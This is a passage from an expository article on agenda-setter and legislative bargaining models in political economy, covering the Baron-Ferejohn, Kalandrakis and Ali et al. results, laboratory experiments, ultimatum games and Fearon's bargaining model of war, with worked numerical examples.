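so x is about 52.6. With a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal and a fallback of zero, A would have kept all 100. Ariel Rubinstein published this model of alternating offers in 1982, and its split approaches half and half as the parties become more patient.

### Three equal players

Majority rule gives much of the advantage back to the proposer. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models a legislature that picks a member at random to propose a division. Bargaining ends if a majority accepts; otherwise, the legislature picks again.

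Suppose A, B and C are equally likely to be picked to propose each time, none of them minds waiting, and they get nothing if they never agree. Before the next draw, all three are in the same position, so each expects a third of the 100 units. If A proposes first, either of the others will accept 33.3. A needs only one of them, so A picks one at random, offers 33.3 and keeps 66.7.

These figures are consistent. Before each draw, every player has a one-in-three chance of proposing and keeping 66.7, and a one-in-three chance of being the chosen partner and getting 33.3, so each player's expected payoff is 33.3.

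To win a vote, the proposer must now offer a member the expected value of the next round rather than the reversion payoff. In the one-shot model with a fallback of zero, A could win B's vote by offering nothing. Here A must offer B a third of the total because B might get to propose next.

For a legislature with an odd number of members, n, who give the next round a weight of δ, the first proposer's share is

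1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n),

and each partner gets δ/n. With 101 perfectly patient members, the proposer keeps about 50.5 per cent and 50 partners get about 1 per cent each. With three members and a δ of 0.5, the proposer keeps 83.3 per cent, because the partner puts less value on the next round.

If A needed everyone's consent, A would have to give B and C 33.3 each and would keep only 33.3. So when the parties are patient, the proposer's advantage comes from being able to leave one party out.

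The derivation also assumes that nobody's offers or votes depend on how others behaved in earlier rounds. Without this assumption, any division can be an equilibrium if there are five or more members and they are patient enough. Theorists usually study only the simpler strategies, partly because more complex ones require more coordination.

### Changing the odds of proposing

Players may have unequal chances of proposing. Kalandrakis (2006), in *Proposal Rights and Political Power*, proved that varying these chances can produce any division of expected shares, however patient the players are. This holds for every voting rule under which adding supporters can't defeat a proposal.

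Kalandrakis (2004), in the working paper of the same title, gives an extreme example. One of three players is a dictator, who can pass any proposal alone and block anyone else's. But she proposes only about 3 per cent of the time, and on average she receives a ninth of the total. She values a unit in the next round at three quarters of a unit now, so she will accept three quarters of a ninth, or a twelfth. The other two players, who have no effective vote, propose the rest of the time. Whichever of them proposes gives her a twelfth and keeps the rest, so each receives four ninths on average.

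Voting rights still matter if the chances of proposing stay the same. But a constitution that carefully balances votes can leave power very unequal if it ignores who gets to propose. Kalandrakis points out that small and large countries in the European Union took equal turns in the presidency of the Council of Ministers, although their number of votes depended on population.

A better chance of proposing doesn't always help, however. Lee and Sethi (2023) designed an experiment around a two-round game in which theory predicts that it hurts. The figures below assume that players don't discount the second round and get nothing if both proposals fail.

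| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of proposing in each round | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Price of a vote in the first round | 36 | 33 | 31 |
| Expected share before the first draw | 24.8 | 33.0 | 42.2 |

The second-round proposer would take all 100 units, so each player's chance of proposing in that round determines how many units it would take to win that player's vote in the first. A and B would both seek C's vote because it takes the fewest units to win, and C would seek B's. Nobody would seek A's, so A gets something only by proposing. This is consistent with Kalandrakis's theorem, which implies that any given division can result from some set of proposal chances, but not that a higher chance always means a larger share.

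### Knowing who will propose next

In the three-player game, A's partner gets a third because nobody knows who will propose next. Suppose instead that a published calendar shows B will make the second and last proposal if A's fails. B would then take everything, leaving C nothing. C therefore has no reason to reject an offer of nothing from A, or needs a token amount at most, so A keeps all or nearly all of the 100.

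In *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (2019), Ali, Bernheim and Fan proved that the same thing happens without a last round. Suppose every proposer can be sure of keeping at least 60, and players value a payoff in the next round at 0.9 times the same payoff now. The members who won't propose next can expect at most 40 between them, which is worth 36 now. A can win the votes of enough of these members by offering them 36, and keep 64. The same reasoning applies to every proposer, so each can be sure of at least 64, then 67.6, and so on up to 100.

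The members don't need to know exactly who will propose next. If a proposal needs q votes, and q is less than the whole membership, it is enough that they can always rule out at least q people as the next proposer. In a legislature of 101 that decides by simple majority, that means ruling out 51. A fixed rotation among parties would let them do this if no party had more than 50 members.

The proposer here, A, can take everything even without ever proposing again, because most of the others won't propose next. This argument fails under unanimity, where A also needs the vote of B, who will propose next.

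B would like to promise C a fair share in the second round. If C believed the promise, C would reject A's offer, and A would have to propose something more equal. But once B had the right to propose, B would do better by keeping everything, so the promise isn't credible.

This creates a problem for open government, because publishing a legislative calendar helps members and the public prepare but may also concentrate power in whoever proposes first. Ali and colleagues note that the US House of Representatives uses calendars and has rules on who gets priority to speak. They also quote Berry and Fowler's (2018) judgement that their conditions "appear to be met in congressional committees". They claim only that predictability should increase a proposer's power, not that real proposers take everything. A legislature could make its choice of proposers less predictable by drawing lots or keeping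 the choice secret, but secrecy makes corruption easier.

### Choosing the cheapest partner

The order of proposers can matter more than the fallback in deciding who will vote yes for the smallest share. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a three-round game in which everybody knows the order from the start. Suppose A proposes first, B second and C third, a proposal needs two votes to pass, and the fallback gives A 20 units, B 30 and C 50.

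| Where bargaining ends | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Round 3 (C proposes) | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Round 2 (B proposes) | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Round 1 (A proposes) | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the third round, C would give A 20 for its vote, because B would require 30. C's strong position in that round gives B a reason to leave C out in the second, where B would give A 20 and keep 80. C can therefore expect nothing if the first proposal fails, so A can get C's vote without giving C anything. C requires the smallest share despite having the best fallback. Apart from one special case, the same is true for any fallbacks that total no more than 100.

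To test whether people could work this out, Agranov and colleagues ran games in groups of three with 195 students at the University of California, Irvine, and 72 at Caltech. The students played each game 15 or 20 times with changing partners, and the results come from the second half of the repetitions.

In the one-round game, the fallback gave the proposer 5 per cent, one responder 5 per cent and the other 90 per cent, so it was obvious which responder would accept a smaller share. In the two-round game, the fallback gave each of the two proposers 5 per cent and the third player 90 per cent. The third player would now accept a smaller share than the other responder, because the third player would not propose next. In the three-round game, all three fallbacks were zero.

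The table covers games in which the players knew the next proposer in advance. Its last two columns include only proposals that gave a substantial share to exactly one partner. (For three rounds, they also leave out cases in which the first proposer would propose again.)

| Game | Predicted share for the first proposer | Caltech proposers who chose the cheaper partner | Irvine proposers who chose the cheaper partner |
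|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Two rounds | 100% | 88% | just over a third |
| Three rounds | 100% | 75% | about half |

In the two-round game, most Irvine proposers made the natural mistake of choosing the player with the lower fallback. Caltech students, who tend to have higher mathematics scores, made this mistake much less often.

First proposers also got far less than the theory predicts. When their proposals passed, they kept well under 75 per cent on average in every game at both universities. In the three-round games, they kept about 50 per cent at Caltech and between 41 and 44 per cent at Irvine. At Caltech, equal splits, either between two players or among all three, made up 22 per cent of accepted first proposals in the one-round game and 52 per cent in the three-round game. At Irvine, the shares were 13 and 81 per cent.

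The Irvine students also played three-round games with less information about who would propose next. The theory predicts that the first proposer gets 100 per cent if players know who is next, about 76 per cent on average if they can rule out one player, and 67 per cent if they know nothing. The observed shares didn't follow this pattern, so the experiment doesn't support the prediction that the first proposer gets more when the next proposer is easier to predict, at least among students who had trouble telling which partner would accept less.

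Agranov and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require proposers to care about fairness. Suppose A is proposing how to split 100 with B, thinks B's minimum demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and expects to get 20 if B refuses. Offering B 40 gives A a 40 per cent chance of keeping 60 and a 60 per cent chance of getting 20, an average of 36. Offering 30 or 50 gives A an average of 35. If A expects nothing after a refusal, A's best offer to B is an equal split.

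Responders also behaved differently, with fairness noticeably affecting their votes in the three-round games but not in the one-round games. Given how responders voted, proposers who shared equally with one partner whose vote was cheap to win were making nearly the best offer available.

The three-round game was harder, but it also started from equal fallbacks, which may have suggested an equal split. The one-round and two-round games used the same set of fallbacks, so comparing them avoids this problem. First proposers' shares also fell from one round to two.

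### When a better fallback is a disadvantage

The reversion point has more influence when talks can break down at any time. In *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) studied three players who divide 100 tokens. In each round, a randomly chosen player makes a proposal. If it fails, there is a one-in-three chance that bargaining ends and the players get their reversion payoffs, which the paper calls disagreement values.

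| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversion payoff | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Predicted average if everyone must agree | 13.3 | 13.3 | 73.3 |
| Predicted average under majority rule | 37.5 | 37.5 | 25 |

If everyone must agree, each player expects its reversion payoff plus a third of the surplus of 40, so Player 3's high reversion payoff is a clear advantage.

Under majority rule, the same fallback leads the other players to exclude player 3, who demands more for a yes vote than they do. After a failed proposal, player 3 has a two-in-three chance of continuing, which is worth 25, and a one-in-three chance of getting 60, and so will accept no less than 36.7. Players 1 and 2 each expect 37.5 if talks continue and nothing if they break down, so each will accept 25. Whoever proposes therefore offers 25 to player 1 or player 2 and keeps 75. Player 3 gets something only by proposing,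 which happens a third of the time, and so expects 25, less than half of the 60 that player 3 would get if the talks broke down.

In an earlier section, where there was a single proposal, a responder with a better fallback lost out to one who would accept less. Here player 3 can also make proposals, but that doesn't make up for being left out of the other players' proposals.

Miller and colleagues tested the theory with 240 students in Bilbao, half under unanimity rule and half under majority rule. The players' fallbacks were 0, 0 and 60; 0, 20 and 40; or 20 each. As the theory predicted, the player with the best fallback received higher offers and earned the most under unanimity rule, but was left out more often under majority rule. Being left out significantly reduced that player's average earnings only when the fallbacks were 0, 0 and 60. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence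 that a good fallback helps a player who has a veto than that it hurts a player whom others can replace.

The veto also made agreement harder to reach. Under majority rule, 77 to 79 per cent of first proposals passed. When everyone had to agree, 46 per cent passed if the fallbacks were equal, 38 per cent if they were 0, 0 and 60, and 30 per cent if they were 0, 20 and 40. The theory predicts that every first proposal passes. Proposers shared more equally with their partners than predicted, and proposals close to the predicted division often failed.

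### Letting others amend the proposal

Baron and Ferejohn also considered an open rule, under which a greedy proposer risks an amendment that replaces the whole plan. The proposer can reduce this risk by offering shares to more people, so that whoever speaks next is likely to prefer a vote on the plan as it stands.

Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) compared the two procedures in the laboratory. The open rule led to more equal divisions, but they took longer to reach. The proposer got more than the other members of the winning coalition under both rules.

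The open rule gives less protection when members know who will get the first chance to amend. Ali and colleagues show that the proposer may then need to share only with that person. In the earlier example with A, B and C, if B has the first chance to amend, A must satisfy B but can still leave C with nothing.

How much A must give B depends on what an amendment can change. Many legislatures have germaneness rules, which require an amendment to stay close to the original proposal's subject. B would have a strong bargaining position if an amendment could replace A's division entirely. If B could move only 10 of the 100 units, A would have much less to lose from an amendment and could offer B much less. Ali and colleagues therefore see an advantage in the US Senate's procedures, since the House limits amendments more strictly.

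They also propose a procedure that allows a vote only after each member of a designated group has, in turn, moved to hold it. If the members are patient and can amend freely, this can produce a fairly equal division even when everyone knows the order in advance. But strict germaneness rules could leave the first proposer with nearly everything.

### More than one setter

Another possible remedy is to let several agenda setters make rival proposals. Some of Niskanen's successors hoped that competition would stop bureaus from producing too much. Eavey (1987) tested this idea in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, using experiments with three-person committees. Duplicating a bureau was not enough to make the outcome more efficient. The outcome depended on how many setters there were and how much they could communicate with committee members.

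The school budget example suggests why a second setter might not help. The median voter wants 50, the fallback is 0, and each of two agencies can put a proposal on the ballot. If each agency gains only when its own proposal wins, each has a reason to propose a budget closer to 50 than its rival's, and competition brings the budget down to 50. But if both want a large school budget and don't care who proposes it, neither gains by proposing less than the other. Both can propose 100, and the voter is no better off than with one setter.

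Communication matters because a rival has to know what voters would prefer to the current proposal. But more talk among the setters themselves could help two agencies agree not to compete.

### Competing to become the setter

Even if only one person may propose, several people can compete for the job. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether such a contest would restore the median voter's favourite budget. The answer depends on whether candidates can commit to a proposal before the election.

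Suppose two candidates for superintendent want budgets of 100 and 70, and both care mainly about winning. If their campaign promises bind them, competition for the median voter's support brings the budget to 50.

If promises aren't binding, the median voter has to judge candidates by what they would propose once in office. With a fallback of 0, one candidate would propose 100 and the other 70, and either budget would pass. The median voter therefore elects the second candidate and gets 70. A third candidate who wanted 50 would be even better for the median voter, but people with moderate views may not think it worthwhile to run. With a fallback of 40, the choice between the first two candidates makes no difference, because either would propose 60, the most the median voter will accept.

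Members of a legislature can also compete with each other for the right to propose. Ali and colleagues extend their model to let members spend resources to influence who gets to propose. If the other members can foresee the result, the first proposer still takes the whole surplus, so the contest affects who benefits but doesn't make the division more equal.

A majority could also take the right to propose away from anyone who abuses it. Diermeier, Prato and Vlaicu (2012), in *Procedural Choice in Majoritarian Organizations*, ask why majorities instead keep supporting powerful chairs, committees and limits on amendments. In their model, the majority decides how likely each member is to propose and can later revoke that decision. Even so, a majority that dislikes risk may give some members more power than others, and this arrangement can survive later challenges.

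## Why agenda setters often get less than the model predicts

Unlike the setter in the one-vote model, real setters often have to guess what responders will accept. This is one reason so many Oregon school boards lost their first vote. Real responders also turn down offers that would leave them better off than the fallback.

### Guessing a responder's limit

Suppose a setter and a responder can divide 100 units, and the setter gets nothing if they fail to agree. The responder's reversion payoff is 40 with probability h and 10 otherwise. He knows which it is, but the setter doesn't. If she offers 40, he always accepts and she keeps 60. If she offers 10, he accepts only if his reversion payoff is 10, in which case she keeps 90.

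Offering 10 gives her an average of 90 × (1 − h), which is more than 60 if h is below one third. If she would get r units without an agreement, she does better to offer 10 when

90 × (1 − h) + r × h > 60.

With r at 30, she takes the gamble whenever h is below one half.

A setter who knows the responder's limit can ignore her own reversion payoff because she never ends up with it, but a setter who is unsure of the limit sometimes does. Suppose h, the chance that the responder rejects an offer of 10, is 40 per cent. Offering 40 is safe and leaves the setter with 60. If her reversion payoff is 0, offering 10 gives her an average of 54, so she offers 40. If it is 30, offering 10 gives her an average of 66, so she takes the risk, and the talks fail 40 per cent of the time. A better reversion payoff for the setter therefore makes disagreement more likely.

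When the setter plays safe, her ignorance benefits the responder. With h at 40 per cent and a fallback of 0, she averages 60 units, whereas a fully informed setter would average 78. The other 18 go to the responder, who often gets 40 when he would have accepted 10. When she gambles, her loss benefits nobody. With h at 25 per cent and the same fallback, she averages 67.5 instead of 82.5, because a quarter of the time the talks fail and the parties lose a surplus of 60.

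The responder can't solve the problem by telling her his limit, since he would say 40 in either case. Private information of this kind is also a standard explanation for wars that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

### Learning from a refusal

A setter who can propose again might start with a low offer and raise it if the responder refuses. But a responder who expects a better offer has a reason to refuse the first one. The economist Ronald Coase described an extreme version of this problem in 1972. He argued that a monopolist selling a durable good can't charge more than its cost of production, because customers will wait for the price to fall.

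In *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, Kirill Evdokimov shows that a setter proposing budgets may escape this problem. A buyer always prefers a lower price, but a voter who wants a large school budget doesn't want a very small one.

Suppose the fallback is 0 and the setter wants the largest budget she can get. The voter's favourite is either 50 or 20, so the most he will accept is 100 or 40. If he refuses her first proposal, the setter will conclude that his favourite is probably 20 and propose 40. A voter whose favourite is 50 would therefore refuse 100 and wait for 40, which is only 10 away from his favourite. But he will accept 60, which is also 10 away. If both sides are very patient, the setter gets about 60 from the voter who wants 50 and 40 from the one who wants 20.

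| Chance that the voter's favourite is 50 | Setter's average with one proposal | Setter's average with repeated proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 | 46 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 80 | 56 |

If a proposal of 100 has an 80 per cent chance of passing, a setter who can make only one proposal chooses 100 and accepts the risk of defeat. Being able to revise the proposal after a defeat hurts her here, because the voter knows she will do it. If the chance is 30 per cent, a single proposal would have to be a cautious 40, so she gains from being able to try 60 first.

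If the voter's two possible favourites are closer together, the setter loses this advantage. Suppose they are 50 and 35, so the later proposal would be 70. A voter whose favourite is 50 won't accept anything above 70 if he can get 70 by waiting, so a patient setter gets 70 from either voter. But if she could make only one proposal, she would do better to ask for 100 when the chance that the voter's favourite is 50 is above 70 per cent.

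A committee can be easier to exploit than a single voter. In Evdokimov's model, each member has private information about something that affects how much all the members want to spend, such as how badly the schools need repairs. If the members are equally well informed and the proposal needs at least two votes, there is an equilibrium in which the setter captures almost all of the decisive voter's gain, provided that everyone is very patient and the information is very precise. This equilibrium depends on the members jointly accepting a proposal that some of them would prefer the committee to reject. The model has many other equilibria, and the setter gets no more than this in any of them.

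Requiring more votes can also help the setter, but only if she can make more than one proposal. Suppose one member is much better informed than the others, and his favourite is 50 if the schools need repairs. If he refuses the first proposal, the setter will propose 40 under the existing rule, but only 30 if she needs another vote. He will therefore accept up to 60 under the existing rule and up to 70 under the stricter one, because 70 is no further from 50 than 30 is. The setter then gets more under the stricter rule when the schools need repairs, provided the members' favourites are close enough that the extra voter would accept 70.

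An agenda setter can follow a refused proposal with a larger one. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, by Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, examines this pattern, which they call leapfrogging. Suppose the fallback is 0, the setter's favourite is 80 and the voter's is either 10 or 60. She first proposes 20. A voter who wants 10 accepts, since he can't expect anything better. A voter who wants 60 refuses, because 20 is 40 away from his favourite and he expects her to propose 80 next, which is only 20 away. She learns from his refusal that he wants 60, so she proposes 80.

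In this example, she could just as well start with 80. But Evdokimov says Ali, Kartik and Kleiner show that in some cases only leapfrogging lets a setter do as well as if she could commit in advance to a whole sequence of proposals.

### When voters don't know the fallback

The setter may also know more than voters do about the reversion point. A superintendent who says that the schools will close if the budget fails may be telling the truth, or she may have money in reserve. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks 1990) extends Romer and Rosenthal's model to the case where only the setter knows the reversion point. Voters then have to consider what her proposal reveals about it.

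If voters believed that only a superintendent facing closure would ask for 100, one with a comfortable reserve would ask for 100 too. A smaller request can be more convincing. Suppose a budget of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of passing and a budget of 90 has a 60 per cent chance. The safer request is less attractive to a superintendent who has little to lose from a defeat than to one facing closure.

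| Budget if the proposal fails | Average from proposing 60 | Average from proposing 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 54 |
| 40 | 59 | 70 |

Only a superintendent who really faces closure prefers to propose 60. These chances are hypothetical, but they show how voters could learn about the fallback from the size of the request.

In *Two-sided uncertainty in the monopoly agenda setter model* (Banks 1993), voters don't know the fallback and the setter doesn't know the voters' preferences. In one equilibrium, setters with different fallbacks make different proposals, so voters can work out the fallback from the proposal. The setter asks for less than she would if everyone knew the fallback, and she is more likely to win. A threat of closure therefore helps her less if voters can't check it, even when it is true.

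Voters' ignorance can also work in the setter's favour. Lupia (1992) gives conditions under which any uncertainty among voters leaves them with a choice between the status quo and the setter's favourite policy. If voters can't tell what a ballot measure would do, they can't reward the setter for moderating it, so the setter has no reason to compromise.

Even then, voters may learn something from her decision to make a proposal. Suppose current policy is 20, and getting a measure on the ballot costs the setter as much as moving policy 10 units away from her favourite. She won't pay this cost for a policy between 10 and 30. A voter whose favourite is 22 can therefore infer that the measure would leave him worse off, and should vote no without reading it. Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, describes a 1994 experiment by Lupia in which the voters saw neither the proposal nor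 the setter's favourite policy, but knew that proposing was costly. Judging by their votes, they often drew the right inference.

### The fear of a cherry-picked proposal

A responder who can't judge a proposal may reject it even when it would benefit both sides. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a setter who privately sees a set of workable policies and proposes one. The responder can judge it only some of the time. When he can't, he has to ask why she picked that policy over the others she might have proposed.

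In their main example, the status quo gives both parties 0. Each policy gives the setter a random payoff x and the responder 2 − x, and both payoffs average 1. About 86 per cent of policies benefit both parties.

Suppose first that the responder can never judge the proposal. The setter will propose her favourite policy, and the more policies she can choose from, the worse her favourite is likely to be for him. With three policies, her favourite gives her about 1.83 on average and him 0.17, so he accepts. With four, it would give her about 2.08 and him −0.08, so he rejects every proposal.

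Suppose an agenda setter can propose one of eight policies, and the person who accepts or rejects it has a one-in-four chance of being able to judge it. The setter can propose her favourite overall, which may pass only if he can't judge it, or her favourite among the policies that benefit them both. If he always accepted proposals he couldn't judge, she would propose her favourite overall too often, and he would lose on average. If he always rejected them, she would have no reason to propose a policy that harmed him, so he would do better to accept.

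In equilibrium, the responder accepts only about 17 per cent of the proposals he can't judge, which makes the setter cautious. She won't propose a policy that harms him unless it is worth at least about three times as much to her as the best policy that would benefit them both. About 84 per cent of her proposals benefit both parties, but he accepts only 34 per cent of all proposals.

| How the setter chooses a proposal | Setter's average payoff | Responder's average payoff |
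|---|---|---|
| She chooses freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| She can commit to mutually beneficial policies where there are any | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| A random draw chooses for her | 0.90 | 1.03 |

The setter would therefore do better to have her proposal drawn at random. As the number of policies grows, the share of her proposals that benefit both parties approaches 100 per cent, but the acceptance rate falls towards 25 per cent, the chance that the responder can judge the proposal.

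The setter may therefore gain by educating the responder, even though the responder will then be better at spotting proposals that harm him. Ali and colleagues suggest that this is one reason lobbyists put so much effort into informing regulators. Offering the responder a menu of policies instead of a single one can also help both sides, but a menu that is too narrow can make acceptance less likely.

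They see the same distrust in the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and the British Parliament's three rejections of Theresa May's Brexit deal. President Woodrow Wilson had negotiated the treaty without consulting the Senate, and critics suspected that its promise of mutual defence was a way of moving power from Congress to the president. In both cases legislators also objected to the terms, so we can't tell from the votes how much the distrust mattered.

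### Setters who had to bargain

Hidden information can't easily explain a laboratory result in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* (Eavey and Miller 1983). The experiment tested whether a setter could impose the outcome that Niskanen's theory predicts, which is her favourite among those that voters prefer to the status quo. The setter in each committee knew how much money each outcome would pay every voter, while the voters knew only their own payoffs.

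Eavey and Miller compared three procedures. Under the open agenda, the setter had no special power. Under weak agenda control, only she could make proposals, but she could make another if one was defeated. Under strong agenda control, she could make one take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and a predetermined status quo followed if the committee rejected it. In some sessions the committees chose from a short list of outcomes, and in others from points on a line.

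Eavey and Miller found that the open agenda often produced the median voter's favourite outcome. Both forms of agenda control moved the outcome in the setter's favour, but by less than the model predicts. Setters proposed outcomes that gave the other members considerably more than was needed to win their votes. Eavey and Miller concluded that a monopoly over proposals lets a setter bargain with a voting body, but not impose her favourite outcome on it.

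Setters with strong control did no better than those with weak control. Palfrey suspects this was because the experiment allowed long discussions, so even under strong control a voter could haggle with the setter before she made her only formal proposal. Some setters may also have been more persuasive than others. The participants had no chance to gain experience with the task, and as of 2014 Palfrey knew of no attempt to repeat the experiment with more modern methods.

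A different experiment by Eavey and Miller, which Palfrey also describes, tested whether committees prefer a fair outcome to the one that theory predicts. In each three-person committee, one member controlled which proposals came to a vote. Theory predicted the core, the outcome that no group with the power to change it would want to change. Committees had usually chosen the core in an earlier experiment by Isaac and Plott, but in that experiment the core also gave everyone a reasonable payoff. Eavey and Miller made the core and the fair outcome different, and committees chose the fair one eight times out of ten. Five-person committees behaved similarly, though their results varied slightly more.

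Salant and Goodstein (1990) offered another explanation for why committees chose the fair outcome. They assumed that people ignore small differences in payoff. If members don't think an extra $1 is worth arguing over, for example, a committee may settle on an outcome even though a majority could each gain $1 by changing it. They used their own experiment to estimate how large a difference people ignore, then applied that estimate to Eavey and Miller's experiment. Only two outcomes were then stable, the core and the fair one. Committees could therefore have chosen the fair outcome without caring about fairness.

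Agenda power sometimes works as theory predicts. Kormendi and Plott (1982) gave one member of a five-person committee the power to block proposals. In theory, this expands the stable outcomes from a single point to the line between that point and the gatekeeper's favourite outcome. Palfrey reports that the results closely matched this prediction for both gatekeepers tested. But the theory allows any outcome on the line, so this is a weaker test than checking whether a setter gets everything the model predicts she can.

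### Refusing money

The simplest experiment on take-it-or-leave-it proposals is the ultimatum game. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. This is the setter model with a single responder and a reversion point of zero, so the proposer should keep almost everything if both players care only about money.

Across many laboratory studies, proposers offer around 40 per cent of the total on average, more than the model predicts, and responders often reject offers below about 20 per cent. A selfish proposer may therefore do best to make a generous offer, which is how Agranov and colleagues explain their results. She knows the responder's fallback but has to guess how much the responder will insist on, so she faces the same kind of gamble as a setter who doesn't know the fallback.

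Palfrey thinks it reasonable to suppose that Eavey and Miller's setters held back for the same reason as proposers in ultimatum games. The two lines of research began independently at about the same time. The experiments differ in that responders in a standard ultimatum game can see how unequal the division is, whereas Eavey and Miller's voters didn't know what the setter would earn, so they couldn't directly compare her payoff with their own.

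Experienced politicians don't treat the game as a matter of money alone either. In *How Do Politicians Bargain?*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues ran ultimatum games with 1,100 sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. The politicians showed a strong partisan bias in all five countries. The bias was about twice as large when they bargained with citizens as when they bargained with other politicians, so a legislator's behaviour towards colleagues may be a poor guide to how they would bargain with the public. In the setter model, a responder's party matters only if it affects what the responder will accept.

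### Trading votes with the chair

People's willingness to return favours can help a setter as well as hurt her. Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* studied committees whose chair could decide only the order of three proposals.

| | Member A | Member B | Member C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's proposal passes | +6 | −2 | −2 |
| B's proposal passes | −2 | +6 | −2 |
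| C's proposal passes | −2 | −2 | +6 |

Each proposal needs two votes. If all three pass, every member gains 2 points, but each proposal harms two of the three members. Suppose the committee votes on A's proposal first, then B's, then C's. If the members are selfish, A and B vote against C's proposal, because nobody can reward them for supporting it. Since they would do this whatever C did earlier, C has no reason to support B's proposal, and neither does A. A's proposal fails for the same reason. Every proposal fails, so the chair gains nothing by choosing the order.

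The chair can gain if some members return favours. B might then vote for A's proposal in the hope that A will support B's. B loses 2 points by doing this and could gain 6, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance that B's proposal passes by more than a third. C can make the same calculation, but by the time the committee votes on C's proposal, A and B have nothing left to gain. Members therefore have good reason to want to go early.

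The experiment at the University of Konstanz used data from 225 participants. Of these, 120 were in sessions with a chair and 105 were in sessions where a computer chose the order at random. They played 12 rounds, with new partners drawn at random in each. Some committees voted openly, while others learned only whether each proposal had passed.

Most chairs chose the order selfishly and gained from it, especially when votes were public. Members still traded votes in ways that favoured early proposals. Members who benefited from the chair's order were more likely to vote for the chair's proposal. Those who suffered from it were less likely to, mainly in secret ballots, but this punishment was too weak to make chairs choose a fairer order. Chairs were also more likely than other members to reward those who had supported them, which may help explain why the punishment was weak. Committees with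 a chair passed more proposals than those with a random order.

Past cooperation can also limit what a setter achieves. Bottom, Eavey and Miller (1996), in *Getting to the Core*, studied groups with two agenda setters and two issues. They compared three explanations of which coalitions formed and what they decided. The only one that fitted the results was a norm against joining a coalition that would require members to vote against the interests of their earlier partners. A concern for fairness to the whole group did not fit. A setter may therefore be unable to win the vote of a member who seems to need only a small concession, because that member feels loyal to an earlier partner who would lose.

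### Fairness, reputation and future votes

If a responder refuses offers he thinks are unfair, the setter model can still work with a different limit on what he will accept. Suppose he insists on at least 30 units out of 100, whatever his fallback. Lowering his reversion payoff from 40 to 30 then gains the setter 10, but lowering it further gains her nothing. The original model would overestimate how much she gains from a very bad fallback, though it would still be right about a moderate one. The responder's minimum may also depend on how the setter got her power, or on how much she keeps, in which case it may change with her proposal.

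A selfish responder can also have reason to refuse a low offer if he will face the same setter again. Suppose they will divide 100 units five times, and his fallback is 0 each time. If he accepts 10 each time, he gets 50 altogether. If refusing the first offer persuades her to offer 40 from then on, he gets 160. This explanation can't account for refusals between strangers who will never meet again, so experimenters often change partners after every round to rule it out. Lupia's design allowed repeated play, and he thought this partly explained why his setters didn't capture everything even when voters were fully informed.

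Voters may also refuse a good offer to prevent later losses. In experiments by Herzberg and Wilson (1991), every committee member paid a fixed cost whenever a proposal passed, and some committees never left a bad starting point. Palfrey notes that a voter in such a game might reject an improvement for fear that it would lead to further changes, each with its own cost.

Members who trade votes weigh the value of the whole exchange. A legislator may vote for a road she doesn't want to win support for a bridge, or reject a good road proposal because its sponsor opposed her bridge. Considered separately, these votes would make her seem too generous in the first case and too demanding in the second. To predict her vote, the setter has to know which other proposals are coming and whether their supporters can see how she voted.

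## Bargaining when the fallback is war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) models negotiations over territory in which the fallback is war. States A and B both want a territory worth 1. In a war, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by a and B's by b, measured as fractions of the territory's value. The reversion payoffs are therefore p − a for A and 1 − p − b for B. These sum to 1 − a − b, so the surplus from a peaceful agreement is a + b, the two states' combined losses from fighting.

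Suppose p is 0.60, a is 0.10 and b is 0.15. A expects 0.50 from war and B expects 0.25. Both do at least as well in peace as in war if A gets from 0.50 to 0.75, which Fearon calls the bargaining range. If A can make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, it takes p + b, or 0.75. If B makes the proposal, A gets p − a, or 0.50. The right to propose is worth 0.25 to either state, which is the total the two save by not fighting.

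The advantage of proposing can outweigh a military advantage. If A's chance of winning were only 0.40, A would still get 0.55 as the proposer, more than it gets as the responder with a 0.60 chance of winning.

The bargaining range depends on three assumptions. The first is that the states roughly agree on who would win. If A puts its own chance at 0.80 and B puts A's chance at 0.50, A insists on at least 0.70 and B won't let A have more than 0.65. In general, no deal is possible once A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of it by more than a + b.

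Both sides must also not enjoy gambling on a war, and they must be able to divide what they are fighting over. Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because states can add money or other issues to a deal, or take turns. But he supposes that nobody thought of alternating the two candidates in the quarrel over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War. A lottery that gave A a 60 per cent chance of the throne would also be better than war for both sides, but the loser would then do better to fight than to accept the result. Powell (2006) therefore argues that indivisibility is really a problem of commitment.

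### The existing division and war

After a refusal, the states may go to war or leave the territory divided as it is. Powell (1996) models the second possibility in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*. The states take turns making offers, and the existing division stays in force until they agree or one of them attacks.

Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it prefers war to the existing division, and satisfied if it doesn't. With the numbers above, A is dissatisfied if it holds less than 0.50, and B is dissatisfied if A holds more than 0.75. A and B can't both be dissatisfied, because war destroys part of what they would be fighting for.

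| A's existing share | Dissatisfied state | A's final share if B must accept A's demand or fight | A's final share if a refusal leaves the division in place |
|---|---|---|---|
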